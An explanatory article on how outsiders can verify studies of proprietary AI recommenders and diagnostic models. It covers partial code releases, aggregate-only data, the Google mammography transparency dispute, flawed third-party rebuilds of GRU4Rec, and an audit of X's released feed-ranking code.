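# Verifying studies of proprietary AI recommenders: partial code release and aggregate-only data

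## What a recommender study contains and why parts of it are withheld

A recommender is software that selects and orders items for each person, such as social media posts, products in a shop, songs or medical treatments. Most large recommenders belong to companies, which publish studies, often with academic partners, of whether people click more, buy more or recover faster when the software chooses for them. Readers of such a study usually cannot inspect the system it describes. The company withholds proprietary components, meaning any code, model parameters, settings, prompts or data that it keeps secret, and it may publish only aggregate data, which are group totals or averages with no individual records. In *Evaluating recommender systems*, a report for the British communications regulator Ofcom, Howard, Neudert and colleagues (2023) conclude that all outside research on recommenders therefore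 has blind spots and relies on assumptions.

### How a recommender chooses

Companies keep their own recommenders secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) described it in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, using company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. They found much the same structure across the major news and social media platforms. These recommenders work in four steps: they find candidate items, predict how users will react to them, combine the predictions into a score, and filter the results.

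The pool of available items can number in the billions, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), far too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app. A procedure that needs little computation therefore picks out a few hundred candidates, about 500 according to Thorburn and colleagues. On platforms where people follow accounts, the candidates may be recent posts from those accounts. Elsewhere, a small model picks them, sometimes one trained to imitate the larger model used in the next step.

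For each candidate item, that larger model estimates the probability that this person will like it, reply to it, share it or report it. Engineers train the model on records of past behaviour, which sets its parameters, the learned numbers needed to reproduce its outputs. Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* that these records show how people responded to items the recommender itself had shown them, so its earlier choices shape what it learns later.

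The predictions then have to become a single number. In its simplest form the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report)

The multipliers w are the ranking weights, and changing them can reorder posts even when the code and the model stay the same. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B, with chances of 5%, 2% and 0.1%, scores 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.20 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply to 2, post A scores 0.07 and post B 0.04, so post A ranks first. Thorburn and colleagues report that some companies set different weights for different users, that some let an algorithm choose them to raise a single target such as retention, and that companies revise them when the interface changes. For example, a bigger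 "like" button attracts more likes, so each one means less. Real formulas also contain terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for suspected low-quality news.

Before the search for candidates, moderation software removes items that break the platform's rules. After scoring, further rules adjust the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for example, penalises successive posts from the same author. Many of these rules depend on thresholds and on/off switches in the production configuration, the settings the live system runs on. These settings may differ from the defaults in any code the company releases. For example, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that all 30 ranking weights default to zero in the code that the social network X has published.

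An outsider who wanted to rerun the whole process would need something different for each step.

| Step | Code | Numbers and settings | User data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates | Search and retrieval code | Parameters of the small model; how many items each source supplies | Accounts followed, past activity |
| Predicting reactions | Code of the model | Model parameters | The person's history; past responses, if the model is to be retrained |
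| Combining predictions | A short formula | Ranking weights as used in production | None, unless weights vary by user |
| Filtering | The rules | Thresholds and switches; parameters of any model that labels items | Items the person has already seen |

According to *TGR* (2026), a paper on one of the newer industrial designs, companies have for a decade built their recommenders as a chain of separately trained models. Some are now merging these models. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by engineers at TikTok's parent company ByteDance, describes a single model that finds candidates and ranks them in two rounds, and reports that it raised the value of goods sold by 9.74%. Lipkina (2026), in *Gryphon-v2*, reports a live test at Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the ranking models that followed them. Such a model still performs the same steps, but its behaviour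 depends less on readable code and more on its parameters, so releasing only the code reveals less than it would for an older system.

### An invented example: the offer study

In an invented example, a firm randomly divides 200,000 users of its app into two groups of 100,000. The control group uses the app as before, while a new AI recommender chooses the offers that the treated group sees. In the control group, 10,000 people (10.0%) accept an offer, compared with 10,600 (10.6%) in the treated group. The firm and its university partners publish the difference, 0.6 percentage points, as the effect of the recommender.

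The paper's availability statement tells readers which data and code they can obtain and how. It provides one table of group totals and a link to the open-source library on which the firm's engineers built the recommender. The library is third-party code and contains nothing about how the firm ranks its offers. The firm withholds its ranking code and model parameters, and it shares no individual-level data, which would have one row per person or event.

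### Three things to verify

A sceptical reader of the offer study might doubt that the analysis is sound, that the effect would appear again, or that users got the recommender described in the paper, and would need different material to check each one.

Checking the analysis means reproducing it. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines this as obtaining the same result with the same input data, methods, code and conditions of analysis. The National Academies expect the original and reproduced results to agree almost bit for bit in many cases. Where a step involves chance and no rerun can match, they want authors to supply the intermediate results as well.

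Reproducing the offer study's result requires a file of 200,000 rows, giving each user's group and whether that user accepted, and the script that turned the rows into percentages. Someone with both could confirm the 10.6% without having the recommender or knowing how the firm ranks offers. With only the published table, that person could confirm little more than that 10,600 divided by 100,000 is 10.6%. The table would not show whether the firm had dropped some users, counted one person's two acceptances as two people, or picked a closing date that favored the result. The National Academies note that researchers make such decisions throughout a study and that the decisions can affect the results.

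Replication means obtaining a consistent result from new data or a newly built system, so it does not require the firm's old records. A second team needs new users, a comparable offer, and either the firm's recommender or a description good enough to build something close to it. A failed replication is hard to interpret. If another company builds a recommender on the same open library and finds 10.0% in one group and 10.1% in the other, the original effect may have been a fluke, the second company's customers may be different, or the withheld ranking code may have produced the whole effect. Howard and colleagues stress that recommenders vary so much in their signals, predictions, weights and re-ranking that no two are the same, and a rebuilt system also lacks the original's history of user responses. The National Academies treat replication as a matter of degree and warn that a failed attempt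 does not by itself show that anything was wrong with the first study.

Readers of the technical literature need to check how each author uses "reproducibility" and "replicability", because the definitions are sometimes reversed. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the reproducibility track of ACM RecSys, a leading conference in the field. The track accepted 51 papers between 2020 and 2025. Its organisers first used "replicability" for repeating an experiment with its original code and data, but swapped the two definitions in 2022 to match the rest of computing. Said and Bellogín also found that papers in the track often add models or measures to the experiment they revisit, so even one labelled a reproduction may not be a strict rerun.

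Neither reproducing nor replicating a result shows that the system described in the paper is the one that ran. Suppose a fault led the firm's engineers to switch off the new model for most of the experiment and show the treated group a list of best-selling offers instead. The file of 200,000 rows would still yield 10.6%, and another team might even find a similar effect with its own recommender, but the paper would be wrong about what caused the difference.

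Publishing the code would not remove this doubt. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) illustrate why in *Accountable Algorithms* with a lottery run by computer. Because the program draws fresh random numbers each time, a reviewer who has the code, the data and the operating environment still cannot tell whether they produced the announced winners. Many recommenders also use randomness, and they change constantly. Kroll and colleagues observe that when a system keeps learning from its users, a disclosed rule may be out of date before anyone has analysed it. Readers therefore need evidence recorded during the experiment that shows which version ran on which day, its production configuration, and which offers each user saw, and the firm must be unable to alter that evidence afterwards.

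### Why companies withhold material

Knott and colleagues spent a year in talks with social media companies about a study of their recommenders. They say that any such study has to protect users' rights and the company's intellectual property. Contracts and the risk of manipulation are also reasons to withhold parts of a study, and the reasons do not all apply to the same parts.

Trade secrecy is the broadest reason for withholding material. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Ranking code, model parameters and ranking weights can all fit that definition. Unlike a patent, which remains in force after the design is published, a trade secret is permanently lost once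 the company publishes it, which helps to explain why companies resist even small disclosures. A competitor could copy in minutes ranking weights that took years of live experiments to tune, and the 9.74% in *OneTrans-V2* gives some idea of what a better ranking model can be worth.

The same argument applies to data. The preamble to the European Union's directive lists business plans, market research, and information on customers and suppliers among the things that businesses keep confidential to stay competitive. A firm could reasonably regard its customer records as this kind of secret, and perhaps even the rate at which customers accept its offers.

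Privacy is mainly a reason to withhold individual-level data. A recommender's records show what people read, bought, watched and ignored, and deleting the names does not make them safe to publish. Kroll and colleagues cite research showing that a few data points can be enough to identify someone. They also note that the law may forbid any disclosure of financial and medical records, and give the US rules for health care providers as an example. Even an ordinary feed can be sensitive. Bekavac and Mayer point out that a count of the left-leaning and right-leaning posts in someone's feed permits inferences about that person's political interests, and European data-protection law gives special protection to information about political opinions. A company can't waive the privacy objection as it could give up a trade secret, because the privacy is its users'.

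Ranking code normally contains no personal data, so privacy is a poor reason to withhold it. Privacy may justify withholding some model parameters, because they can retain traces of the records used to train the model. For the records themselves, researchers commonly compromise by publishing group totals, sometimes with differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise so that the totals reveal almost nothing about any one person.

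Contracts can prevent authors from sharing data and code even when they are willing to. University researchers who analyse a firm's records commonly sign an agreement not to pass them on, and the firm may have obtained some of its data from retailers, hospitals or advertisers on similar terms. Contracts also cover code when the firm licenses part of its recommender from a supplier. The National Academies ask authors to publish enough for others to repeat an analysis, with an exception for cases like these, where policies on non-public data prevent it. But a contract is a weaker justification for withholding material than the secrecy or privacy interests behind it, because the parties chose its terms and could have agreed at the outset to let an independent checker see the data.

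One risk of disclosing a recommender's rules is that people will game them. Kroll and colleagues argue that if tax cheats knew which entries on a return the US tax authority treats as signs of fraud, they would change those entries, and the signs would no longer help detect fraud. In the same way, a spammer who knew that a reply counts ten times as much as a like would manufacture replies, and honest users would see a worse feed. Howard and colleagues list publishing granular design details among the things that let bad actors game a recommender. Bekavac and Mayer want far more disclosure than companies now give, but accept that a full account of moderation rules and safety thresholds would help coordinated groups evade them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), on fairness towards businesses that sell through online platforms,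 does not require platforms to disclose algorithms, or any information that would reliably let someone deceive consumers by manipulating search results.

The risk of gaming is an argument for withholding code, weights and thresholds. It is a weak reason to withhold data from a finished experiment, although detailed records of where the system placed each item could help someone infer the rule. The argument is limited even for code, because people can game a system only through things they can easily change. A seller can reword an offer overnight but can't control which records the engineers used for training, so a general description of the training data would help a cheat much less than a list of weights.

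In the offer study, the script that counted acceptances and divided by 100,000 contains no ranking logic or personal data and is useless to a spammer, so only a contract could prevent its release. The firm may well have good reasons for withholding the ranking code and the parameters, but readers cannot test them. Bekavac and Mayer ran into the same problem with X, where outsiders could not tell from the released code whether trade secrecy or security justified a given omission.

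## Taking stock of a release and rebuilding from third-party open code

In the offer study, the firm released one table of totals and a link to a public library. A reader can judge such a release by listing everything a complete one would contain and marking each item as released, available on application, described only in words, or absent. Each missing item rules out different checks. Readers may be able to recompute every accuracy figure even when the model is withheld, or be unable to recompute any despite having thousands of lines of code.

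### An inventory of the release

| Item | What a reader cannot do without it |
|---|---|
| The study's own code | See how the parts fit together, or find mistakes that the paper's description hides |
| Third-party libraries, with version numbers | Run the code as the authors ran it, since an update can change how a library behaves |
| Hyperparameters | Train the model again in the same way |
| Model parameters | Obtain the system's output for a new case |
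| Training data | Retrain the model, see which groups it learned little about, or check that no test case was also a training case |
| Test data | Rerun the evaluation, or see whom the authors left out |
| Per-case predictions with true outcomes | Recompute the error rates, try another threshold, or compare subgroups |
| Analysis code | See how the authors turned individual records into published figures |

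Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model parameters. A full list is short and normally contains no personal data, so authors need a good reason to leave it out.

Some items can partly substitute for others. Researchers can test a model on new cases without its training data if they have its parameters and the code that runs it. If they instead have the training data, training code and hyperparameters, they can train a new model that should behave much like the original but may not match it exactly, because training usually involves randomness. Per-case predictions reveal much less than either set of materials, but a file with one score and one true outcome per person is enough to recompute the headline accuracy without any code, model parameters or medical images.

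The firm in the offer study has released one of the eight items on this list, the third-party library, and less than that if the link does not give the version its engineers used. The table of totals is not on the list.

### The dispute over Google's mammography system

A dispute in medical imaging shows how authors defend a partial release. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, January 2020) reported that a Google model detected breast cancer on X-ray images better than human readers did. The model is a diagnostic system, not a recommender, but it raises the same difficulty because Google built it partly on open libraries, did not release the finished system and tested it on records that others could not freely obtain. According to HealthDay (2020), the system's rate of false alarms was lower by 5.7 percentage points on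 US data and 1.2 points on UK data, and its rate of missed cancers was lower by 9.4 and 2.7 points.

That October *Nature*, which had published the study, printed a critique by Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. The critics said that outsiders could not check the results, because the paper came without code and its written description had gaps. They did not claim that the results were wrong. The system combined three neural networks, which analysed individual lesions, each breast and the whole case. The critics listed the basic training settings that the paper gave for each network.

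| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Missing | 0.0001 | Missing |
| Learning rate schedule | Missing | Stated | Missing |
| Optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum | Adam | Missing |
| Momentum (how far earlier adjustments carry over) | Missing | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Batch size (cases per adjustment) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
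| Epochs (length of training) | Missing | 120,000 | Missing |

Of the 16 entries that apply, eight were missing and one was unclear. The paper also omitted the settings for augmentation, the random changes engineers make to training images so that a model learns to handle variation. The critics noted that these settings can considerably affect performance.

Haibe-Kains and colleagues wanted the code, the trained model and the data, but they also set out what the Google team should do if it couldn't release everything. If the code would not run outside Google, the team could still publish it with documentation, and use a small public or artificial dataset to show how the system processes images. If the model parameters might reveal something about patients, differential privacy could reduce the risk. If the images had to stay private, the team should release the model's prediction and the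 true label for each case. At the very least, some highly trained independent investigators should be able to see the data and verify the analysis. In a statement from the University Health Network (UHN, 2020), the Toronto hospital group where he works, Haibe-Kains called the study "beautiful" on paper but said it had "little to no scientific value" if others couldn't learn from it.

Seven Google employees, led by McKinney, answered in the same issue. They said that most of the work built on open-source code that Google had released, including ResNet and MobileNet, two general-purpose image-recognition networks, and toolkits for object detection and augmentation. Much of the remaining code, they said, moved data in and out and coordinated training across Google's internal computers, and had "scant scientific value" for anyone else. The US images belonged to a hospital system, whose ethics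 board had approved sharing them with Google alone as a trusted party. The UK images, the larger of the two sources, came from a database called OPTIMAM, to which any researcher can apply. The team thanked the critics for pointing out the missing hyperparameters and supplied them in an addendum, along with more detail on augmentation. They declined to release the trained model, writing that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device and that its parameters might expose patients' data.

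### How well the defence holds up

The claim about public code may well be true, but it covers less of the system than it seems to. The public ResNet code describes a type of network that works equally well on photographs of dogs. Google turned such networks into a cancer detector with its training data, hyperparameters and method of combining three models, none of which is in the public code. The links in the reply also lead to the latest version of each repository, not the one Google used. If the firm in the offer study defended its ranking system by pointing to its open library, that defence would be just as weak.

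The description of the rest of the code as internal plumbing is partly convincing. Code that divides a training run among Google's own machines is useless elsewhere, so readers lose little without it. But code that feeds data to a model can determine which images the model receives, at what resolution and in what order, and a mistake there can change the results without showing up in the paper. Even when outsiders have no use for a piece of code, that isn't a reason to withhold it. The critics had already answered the point about dependencies by asking for code that people could read even if they couldn't run it.

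The addendum supplied the settings that the table had listed as missing. The team could have published them in January, but it took outsiders with a checklist to get them. Readers of other studies can do the same, since a specific list of gaps is harder to refuse than a general request for transparency. An addendum can't prove that the engineers used the listed settings, which would take the code or a record of the training run.

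The Google team's strongest case for not releasing everything was on patient data. The team did not own the US images, and the ethics board had weighed the risk of sharing them with one careful recipient, not of releasing them publicly. Outside researchers had at least a possible route to the UK images through a database, but access alone would not let them reproduce the result. They would also need to know which women were in the test set and what score the system gave each of them.

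The critics' smallest request for data was a file of per-case predictions and labels, which would have supplied the scores. McKinney and colleagues did not respond to it. They might have objected that the hospitals' terms covered even derived data, but a later study from the same research programme suggests that such terms do not always prevent its release. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) also used OPTIMAM images, which remain available only on application, but it included the derived dataset behind its main findings as a supplementary table.

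The argument about medical devices is a good reason not to put a working cancer detector on the internet, where a clinic might use it on patients. It does not apply to a few independent investigators who run the model on old images under an agreement. To protect the privacy of the model parameters, the critics pointed to differential privacy as an existing technique, while the Google team called the protection of such models a subject of active research. The usual technique adds noise during training, so Google would have had to train a new model, and its accuracy might have differed from the published figures. The Google team also wrote that medical technology must remain "a sustainable venture", which is a legitimate commercial reason for secrecy but has nothing to do with patients' safety.

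The Google team gave good reasons for withholding the images and for refusing to release the model without restrictions, but weak reasons for withholding the code and none for withholding the predictions.

### What later evaluations found

Three later studies, each co-written by Google employees, tested descendants of the 2020 system, but none of the studies reran the original experiment.

In *Triaging mammography with Artificial Intelligence*, Friedewald, Sieniek and colleagues used a variant at Northwestern University in Chicago to decide which women's mammograms a radiologist should read immediately. They dropped the breast model to simplify deployment. To save computing time, they averaged 20 runs on randomly altered copies of each woman's images, instead of the original study's 500. They chose a threshold that would have flagged 14.4% of the hospital's past cases and kept it fixed. In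 the live study, the system flagged 245 of 855 women (29%), including all six whose cancers were confirmed through the usual follow-up of a screening mammogram, but six cases are too few to say much about accuracy.

The largest test, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, March 2026), ran version 1.2 of the system on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services of the UK's National Health Service (NHS). It counted any cancer diagnosed within 39 months, including those the original screening had missed. The system caught 54.1% of these cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with the reader's 95.2%. So this version found more cancers but raised slightly more false alarms, whereas the 2020 paper reported improvements in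 both. The results are compatible because Kelly and colleagues deliberately set the thresholds to favour finding cancers, but the comparison shows how much a headline result can depend on one configuration setting.

Kelly and colleagues then connected the system to 12 live screening sites in London, where it scored 9,266 cases without influencing care. In roughly the first two weeks, it flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team had set the thresholds on images from about 2016, and since then the X-ray machines, the women attending and the readers' habits had all changed. After the team raised the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. A reader of the 2020 paper who had obtained the model, but not a threshold suited to local machines, could have had the same problem and wrongly concluded that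 the published accuracy was false.

In British screening, two people read each mammogram, and a panel settles disagreements. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with version 1.2 of the AI system and had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate 8,732 cases drawn from 45,602 women. The final decisions caught 49.2% of cancers with the system and 48.0% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while the readers' total working time fell by an estimated 40%. Arbitration removed most of the system's ability to spot cancers early, as the panels overruled 93 of its correct recalls. A release of parameters and test data would let others reproduce only the model's accuracy on its own, which doesn't show the effect of arbitration.

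These studies also show why the inventory includes training data. Warren and colleagues disclosed that images from Siemens machines made up 0.9% of the system's training data, although Siemens supplies about 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. On Siemens images, the share of cancers caught was 5.7 percentage points lower with the AI system than without it. This estimate is very uncertain because the group included only 35 cancers, but without the disclosure nobody would have known to check Siemens images separately. Kelly and colleagues also had to replace women whose images Google had already used to train or test the system, which they could not have done without a list of those women.

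The later evaluations make it more believable that Google had a capable system in 2020. They can't confirm the 2020 figures, because version 1.2 has a different architecture and the populations and thresholds also differed. The evaluations are also only partly independent of Google. NHS hospitals supplied the records, a public body funded the British research and a hospital physicist's team led one of the papers, but nobody could have run these tests without Google's cooperation. Xi and Golden (2026) still say in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, a company blog post on the two British studies, that more work is needed to prove that the system is effective in clinical practice.

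### What happens when people rebuild a recommender

McKinney and colleagues wrote that, even without the code, competent investigators should "be able to learn from and expand upon our approach". The same argument could apply to the offer study, for anyone willing to build a recommender on its open library. Research on recommenders offers some evidence of how such rebuilds turn out.

Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *The Effect of Third Party Implementations on Reproducibility*, examined six attempts to rebuild GRU4Rec, a well-known recommender that predicts which item a shopper will look at next. GRU4Rec keeps a memory of the current visit and updates it after every click. The people who rebuilt it had an easier task than anyone rebuilding a proprietary system, because the official code had been public for years. They rewrote it mainly because the original depends on Theano, a software framework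 its makers have abandoned.

One of the six was part of Microsoft Recommenders, a popular collection of example code. It was a different algorithm that shared little with GRU4Rec except the name and one type of network layer. It was also so slow at ranking that its demonstration ranked only 50 items at a time. The other five followed the original design, but none had all its features and most had several bugs.

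To measure how much worse the rebuilds performed, Hidasi and Czapp trained them and the official version on public records from five online shops. They then checked how often the item a shopper viewed next was among the model's top 20 suggestions. They also repaired the rebuilds in stages, as a careful user might, and switched off features in the official version until it matched each rebuild, neither of which outsiders can do with a proprietary system. The comparison separates losses caused by bugs from losses caused by missing features. These are the results for two of the rebuilds on the shop dataset Yoochoose, with one of the two training methods.

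| Rebuild | Official version, all features | Official version, only the rebuild's features | Rebuild as downloaded | Rebuild after major repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU4REC-pytorch | 68.0% | 45.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| Torch-GRU4Rec | 68.0% | 66.9% | 66.7% | No further repairs made |

(Hidasi and Czapp first fixed anything that stopped the downloaded code from running at all, which for Torch-GRU4Rec was a single typing error.)

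Someone who trusted the GRU4REC-pytorch rebuild would have concluded that GRU4Rec hardly works. About 31 points of the shortfall came from bugs that a skilled programmer could fix, and most of the rest came from missing features. Popularity was a poor guide, since more users had endorsed GRU4REC-pytorch than the far more accurate Torch-GRU4Rec.

Many of the faults were small and hard to see. GRU4REC-pytorch applied one mathematical step twice and did not clear its memory properly between one shopper's visit and the next. In another rebuild, a setting for the share of connections to drop during training controlled the share to keep, so a user who entered 20% would have dropped 80%. The original trains using the optimizer Adagrad with momentum, an option all the rebuilds lacked because the standard Adagrad in the public libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow does not offer it. If a paper mentioned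 only Adagrad, a reader would therefore use the wrong procedure. In a rebuild in the toolkit Recpack, data-handling code of the kind the Google team considered scientifically unimportant grouped shoppers' visits incorrectly when it fed them to the model, which slowed training and changed what the model learned.

The study is limited to one algorithm, and Hidasi is the main developer of the official version. The team also tuned the hyperparameters on the official version and reused them for the rebuilds, some of which might have done better with their own. But anyone can check the bugs in the public code, and tuning is unlikely to explain a fall from 68% to 12%.

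### Reproducible results that simple methods beat

Even a successful rebuild can undermine the original paper. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and Cremonesi (2019) tried to reproduce neural-network recommenders published at leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They succeeded with 12 and compared each with much simpler methods, such as recommending whatever people with similar histories had chosen. Simple methods could outperform 11 of the 12. An earlier, smaller study from the same line of research, *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), found that 6 of 7 neural methods did not consistently beat carefully tuned simple methods. In one case, recommending the most popular items to everybody scored best on some measures.

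The original papers claimed progress by comparing new models with other methods, and Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues criticize how those methods were chosen and tuned. A new model's published accuracy can be reproducible even if the claim that it is an advance is wrong. A similar doubt applies to the offer study. Its control group used the app as before, so the extra 0.6 percentage points do not show that the firm needed a sophisticated recommender. A list of best-selling offers might have done as well. Another company could test that with the open library and a best-seller list, without the firm's proprietary components, though only for its own customers.

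The field now produces more reproducibility papers, but a smaller share of them repeat a specific earlier experiment. Said and Bellogín count two papers in the reproducibility track of the RecSys conference in 2020 and 22 in 2025. In their list, 7 of the 8 papers from the first three years name an earlier paper that they reproduce, compared with 8 of the 21 from 2023 and 2024, after the organisers had begun to accept new datasets, tools and surveys. For 2026 the organisers narrowed the track again and now ask authors to document their hardware and software environment, one of the gaps that the inventory is meant to expose. Said and Bellogín also found that the papers repeatedly use a small set of public datasets and algorithms. A method whose results are confirmed on those datasets may still perform differently for a particular firm's customers.

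### How to interpret a rebuild

If another company builds a recommender on the offer study's library, tests it on its own customers and finds no effect, the GRU4Rec results suggest two possible explanations besides those already given. The rebuild may contain bugs, or it may lack a feature that the paper never mentioned. Hidasi and Czapp could tell these apart only because they had the official version to run alongside. Without an official version, a rebuilder who gets 12% where the paper reports 68% cannot tell whether the mistake is in the original work or the rebuild.

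A reader can also calculate the margin of error due to chance. With 100,000 people in each group, the offer study's 0.6-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.3 points. If a company tests its rebuild on 5,000 people in each group, the margin is about ±1.2 points, twice the difference it is trying to detect. The test would usually be inconclusive even if the company's recommender were as good as the original.

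Readers learn more from a failed rebuild if the builder has ruled out some of these explanations. The builder can first check the new code against a public system with known results, then try a range of plausible values for every missing setting and report the results for the whole range. If the rebuild passes the first check and no plausible setting produces an effect close to the published one, either the original result is wrong or something in the withheld code produced it. Only the authors can say which, so readers have good reason to ask them.

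A successful rebuild shows that a system of this general kind can produce an effect of this size, which makes the original claim more believable. It does not show that the firm counted its 10,600 acceptances correctly, or that its own recommender caused them. The rebuilt system may reach a similar figure by a different route. Builders who know the published number also tend to look for bugs while their result is too low and stop when it matches, which produces some of the agreement. Two teams can also agree because they share an error. Bekavac and Mayer cite Hidasi and Czapp, who found that flawed ways of testing recommenders spread through the literature because later papers copied them from earlier ones.

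Much of the work in a rebuild is programming, and AI coding agents have greatly reduced it. An agent can read a paper, find the public libraries and write a working version, then repeat the process many times with different guesses about the missing settings. This makes it practical to report a range of results where a human team might have managed a single attempt. However, an agent still has to guess any setting the paper omits, such as the learning rate, and it may fill the gap with code from a popular public rebuild, including its bugs. It also cannot supply the firm's customers or their past responses.

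When rebuilding takes little effort, it is easier to guard against stopping as soon as a rebuild matches the published figure. A reader can remove the results from the paper, have several agents build the system separately from what remains, and finalize all the versions before comparing any of them with the published figure. If the versions disagree widely, the description leaves out too much to rebuild the system from it. If they agree with one another but not with the paper, the most likely explanations are an error in the original, an undescribed component, or a mistake that all the agents copied from the same public code.

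## Reading a partly released codebase

Some companies publish part of their own ranking code, which gives outsiders much more to read than the offer study's link to a library. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published the most. In March 2023 it released substantial parts of the code behind its For You feed, which it updated in July 2023 and September 2025. In January 2026 it opened a second repository (a public folder of code with a record of every change) for a rewritten version of the system, and has updated that repository several times since.

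The README, or introductory file, in X's original repository lists components for storing posts, finding candidates, ranking them and filtering the results. X says there that it left out a top-level build file, which is needed to assemble the components into one working program. Outsiders can therefore read this code but can't easily run it as a whole.

Bekavac and Mayer used the September 2025 version to find out how much an auditor could learn from such a release. A review of 176 algorithm audits had found only one that inspected source code, and it dealt with mobile news apps.

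### Working backwards from the feed

The original repository contains about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services. It doesn't include the ranking weights, thresholds or language-model prompts, which X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore start with the assembled feed and work back in five steps to what produced it.

1. List the components to look for. A company's help pages and its engineers' posts show which parts it describes as live or new. In X's case these included paid verification and Grok, the large language model that X uses to label posts. Bekavac and Mayer use such statements only to guide the search, never as evidence of what the code does.
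2. Find the code that assembles the feed, and follow its connections to each component on the list.
3. Check that each component is reachable, meaning that the pipeline serving the feed actually leads to it. Set aside any code that nothing uses.
4. Trace every signal to its source. The trace ends either inside the repository or at something missing, such as an external service, an unreleased module or a setting that X supplies from elsewhere.
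5. Classify each component by how much of it a reader can inspect, and record every missing item as a dead-end.

The repository's history shortens the search. X released the September 2025 update as a single batch of changes that added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195, so a comparison with the previous version shows what was new. Bekavac and Mayer tied every finding to one permanently archived version, so others can look up the same lines even after X changes the code.

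They used Anthropic's Claude models to find definitions and trace references across files, then checked each claim about the code themselves. With that kind of help, two people can audit a very large codebase, and the main obstacle is what the company left out.

### Four classes of component

Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four classes.

| Class | What the release contains | What a reader can learn | Example from X |
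|---|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | How the component behaves | The formula that turns an account's reputation into a score from 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, without the values used in production | What the component does, but not how strongly | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| III: interface only | A call to an external service or model | Which signals come back, but not how the service produces them | The component that attaches Grok's labels to a post |
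| IV: opaque | Only a name | That something of that name exists | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra routes into people's feeds |

The reputation formula shows how much a reader can do with a Class I component. X first calculates an account's PageRank, a number r that rises when well-followed accounts follow it. It then computes

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(r)

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 100. An account with r = 0.001 scores 94, and one with r = 0.000001 scores 58, so a thousandfold drop in PageRank costs 36 points. (A further adjustment lowers the score of accounts that follow many more people than follow them.) Anyone can repeat this calculation from the code.

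However, the classes measure only how visible a component is, not how much it matters. In the 2025 code, the reputation score can affect the feed only as one input to the ranking model, which X has not released. A reader can therefore calculate an account's reputation to the nearest point without knowing whether it affects anyone's feed.

An auditor of the offer study would have nowhere to start, because without any of the firm's own code they wouldn't know even the names of its components.

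### One post's path through the code

Bekavac and Mayer follow one post through the 2025 code to show how the classes work together. The post is a reply by an author the viewer does not follow. The author has a blue checkmark, which X sells as part of a subscription.

A component called tweet-mixer finds the reply by merging about 35 sources of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow. Settings outside the code determine which sources run and how many posts each supplies (Class II), and several of the sources query external indexes (Class III). The reply must then be less than 48 hours old, and it can't be a duplicate or something the viewer has already seen. The code contains these rules and their limits (Class I).

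Next, the system fetches the reply author's checkmark status, a precomputed measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels. These all come from external services (Class III), as do the predictions of the ranking model, Navi, which estimates the probabilities of 15 kinds of reaction. The released code combines these probabilities in a weighted sum, but X sets the weights elsewhere (Class II).

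That sum is the reply's base score. Two factors then reduce it, one because the viewer does not follow the author and the other because the post is a reply. Both have a default value of 0.75:

final score = base score × 0.75 × 0.75 = base score × 0.5625

The two default factors would lower a reply's base score from 0.40 to 0.225, just below an original post that scored 0.23 and came from an account the viewer follows. But X can override the defaults in production. If it had set both factors to 0.9, the reply would score 0.324 and rank first.

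After scoring, four optional filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. A reader can see how each filter uses its label, but not how Grok assigns it. The system then places the remaining posts among about twenty other modules, such as advertisements and suggested accounts, at positions fixed in the code (Class I). One of these modules, a video carousel, depends on a product for which X has released no code (Class IV).

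The audit traces the reply's route in detail, but it doesn't show whether the reply would appear in the viewer's feed, because that depends on Navi's predictions and the production settings.

### Thirteen dead-ends

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where code that serves the feed depends on something missing from the release.

| Missing item | Class | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model, with its inputs and learned parameters | III | How does X score posts, and how much do checkmarks and Grok's labels count? |
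| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model that is off by default | III | Does it rank posts, and how? |
| The services that supply interest-similarity scores | III | How do a viewer's interests affect ranking? |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | II | How does an author's reputation affect ranking? |
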